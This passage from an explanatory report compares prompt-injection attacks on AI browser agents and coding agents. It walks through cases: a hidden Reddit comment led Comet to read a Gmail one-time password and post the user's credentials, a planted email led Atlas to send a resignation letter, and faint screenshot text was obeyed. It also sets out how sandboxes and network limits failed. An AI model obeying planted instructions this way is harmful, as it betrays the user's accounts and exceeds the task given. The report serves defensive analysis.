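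- Hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make a coding agent retrieve sensitive data with the developer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) explained in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

*Agentic Browser Security* describes an attack that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw two days after they reported it.

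The planted instruction was in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to ask Comet to summarize the page. The agent then did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
2. It started a new login, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
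4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

An attacker could use these to take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary.

Perplexity's first fix for Comet was incomplete. A later one seemed to work, but Chaikin and Sahib published their findings on 20 August 2025 and then discovered that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

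In October, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated another attack on Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, they hid an instruction in faint blue text on a yellow background, and the agent followed it. They suspect that Comet used text-recognition software to extract the words and passed them to the model with the user's question, but they couldn't inspect Comet's code. If they are right, the model received the attack as text, the form that Liu and colleagues found models more likely to obey. The attack is therefore weak evidence that models are easier to fool through images.

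Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another AI browser. It resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones, even when the user had only asked it to open the page.

Cline's issue-sorting agent and Comet both gave the model text from strangers without clearly separating it from the model's real instructions. Developers can make this mistake with either kind of agent and can fix it without changing the model, although a model may still obey text that is correctly labeled as untrusted.

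### OpenAI's Atlas browser

In December 2025, OpenAI published an attack on Atlas that the company's own automated attacker had found. The attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, treated it as an instruction and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI's attacker could try each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before choosing a final version, an advantage that outside attackers lack. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI trained the agent on these attacks and used them to strengthen the safeguards around it.

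The company compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials.

OpenAI announced in July that it was closing its Atlas browser, which had been available for only ten months (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). The risk remains because the company moved some of the browser's agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026).

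### How the harm differs

An attack on a coding agent can harm people who have never used one. The roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered Cline tool came from people who had no part in the project's decision to let an agent read its issues. The potential harm was much greater, because the publishing credentials could also be used to publish Cline's editor extension. adnanthekhan warned that a malicious update could have run on the computers of millions of developers, with access to their source code and passwords.

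A browser attack usually harms the person whose agent reads the planted text, and others who share that person's accounts or data. A single Reddit comment could still affect everyone who asks a vulnerable agent to summarize the page, but each person's agent would have to read the comment and follow its instructions. In the Cline case, an attacker needed to manipulate only one agent to affect many people.

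Once the agent obeys, the browser attack takes less technical work than the Cline attack, which required several more steps to get from the agent to the publishing credentials. Comet was already logged in to the user's email, so the attacker didn't have to write any malicious code. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but Chaikin and Sahib point out that this protection is useless when an agent opens both sites on the user's behalf.

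Some harm is also easier to undo. Cline could withdraw the altered package and issue new credentials, and users could uninstall OpenClaw. Nobody can make a leaked email private again, though the same is true of source code or passwords that a hijacked coding agent sends to an attacker.

These differences depend on what the user or developer has connected to the agent. For example, a browser agent logged in to a developer's package registry might be able to release software, but a coding agent without publishing credentials can't.

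### How products limit access

Coding products mainly rely on sandboxes, network limits and checks on commands. In the Cline case, the sandbox failed because files could still pass from the agent's temporary environment to the publishing job, even though the agent had no permission to change the code. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that the sandboxes of leading coding agents can also fail.

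A network limit can stop an agent from downloading malicious code or sending out secrets, but only if it blocks the address the attacker uses. In the attack adnanthekhan demonstrated, the malicious package came from GitHub, which a coding agent often needs to reach, so a limit that allowed GitHub wouldn't have stopped the download. The limit might have stopped the code from sending secrets to the attacker's own server, but the publishing job could still have leaked them if it had no such limit.

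Cline's agent ran automatically when an issue arrived, so no one had a chance to stop the attack by rejecting the command. Even a careful reviewer might have approved it, because it appeared to install an ordinary helper package and didn't show the code that would run during installation. Cline has since removed the agent and decided that future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. This is a stronger protection than requiring approval, because the agent can't run commands at all.

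Browser products restrict which accounts and websites an agent can access more than which commands it can run. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode meant to keep users in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Chrome's agent is designed to access only websites relevant to its task.

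How well these limits work depends on the user's task, as the attacks on Comet and Atlas illustrate:

| Limit | Comet: giving away a login | Atlas: sending a resignation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Would stop it, because the agent couldn't read the user's email | Would also stop the task, which needs the email account |
| Access only to sites the task needs | Would stop it, because summarizing a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail | Wouldn't stop it, because the attack and the task use the same account |
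| Confirmation before posting or sending | Would work if the user read the request and refused | Would work if the user read the request and refused |

Limiting which accounts and sites an agent can use works best when the task needs little access. When the task involves email, the user may have to rely on confirmation requests, which people tend to stop reading carefully when they see too many. OpenAI also recommends giving agents narrower instructions, because a malicious email can more easily influence an agent told to take whatever action an inbox needs.

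The most restrictive option is to turn the agent off. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research to prevent data theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Like Cline's decision to remove its issue-sorting agent, this protects users by giving up the features that created the risk.

### Planted instructions on the public web

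Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and few of those that researchers have found try to steal data. In the most detailed count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 suspicious phrases, then removed false matches such as tutorials about prompt injection. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

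This is lower than the one in 78,000 implied by the figures Seip and colleagues cited. The larger total of about 15,300 instructions includes some 3,300 that Khodayari and colleagues found through targeted searches outside the crawl, so it can't be divided by the number of addresses in the crawl to get a rate.

These are the purposes of the instructions in the larger total. Some had more than one:

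| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

In the crawl, website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Only 220 were in user contributions such as comments, which Chaikin and Sahib used to attack Comet. But crawls miss much of social media and everything behind a login, where such attacks may be more common.

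Working only from screenshots may reduce an agent's exposure on today's web, because the agent would miss most of these instructions. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as page metadata, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that only 236 were visible to people. A browser agent that also reads the page's text or code could encounter more of them. However, the faint text in the Comet demonstration shows that an agent can sometimes read what a person can't.

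Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each in four formats. The models obeyed 3.9% of the time when given plain text and 1.1% when given the page's HTML code, which can reveal that an instruction is hidden. Part of that difference may be because the code for many pages was too long for some models to process. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure how often a complete agent would carry out a harmful action.

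Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after searching several versions of the same public archive. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, or attempts to keep AI systems away. The malicious ones were generally unsophisticated, but their number rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a small base. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

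*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It argues that attackers are already using prompt injection on the web, and describes a scam page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI system approve its advertisement. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad-checking system. Of the planted instructions Unit 42 found, 14.2% aimed to destroy data, while harmful commands of all kinds made up only about 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. The two teams collected their samples differently, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

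These searches provide no good evidence that the web contains a higher proportion of dangerous instructions than GitHub does. Khodayari and colleagues found at most 170 instructions that tried to steal data or run harmful commands, or one for every 7 million web addresses. Nakibly and Babo found one attack in every 3.3 million GitHub items. The two searches defined attacks differently, and both could miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. A browser agent may still face more attacks than a coding agent if it opens many more pages or visits riskier ones.

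### Why incident counts don't give a success rate

Public reports reveal some successful attacks and almost no failed ones. Suppose 12 attacks on coding agents and four on browser agents succeeded in a year, and all 16 were reported. If attackers had made 12,000 attempts on coding agents and 400 on browser agents, the success rates would be 0.1% and 1%. Coding agents would have three times as many reported incidents but one-tenth the success rate.

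Incident counts depend partly on how widely a product is used. A popular product gives attackers more opportunities, so it can have more incidents than a rarely used one even if each attack is less likely to work.

Some successful attacks are also easier to discover than others. Cline's build records were public, so adnanthekhan could look for tampering, and anyone could inspect the altered package. A browser agent that forwards a private email may leave no public trace, and the user may never notice. Reported incidents could therefore overstate how common attacks on coding agents are relative to attacks on browser agents.

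Demonstrations have a different bias, because researchers choose which products to examine and usually publish the attacks that work. Comet isn't necessarily more vulnerable than a less thoroughly tested browser just because several attacks on it have succeeded. A developer could better estimate the real success rate by recording how often its agents read planted instructions and how often they obeyed them, though it would still miss attacks that its detection software failed to recognise.
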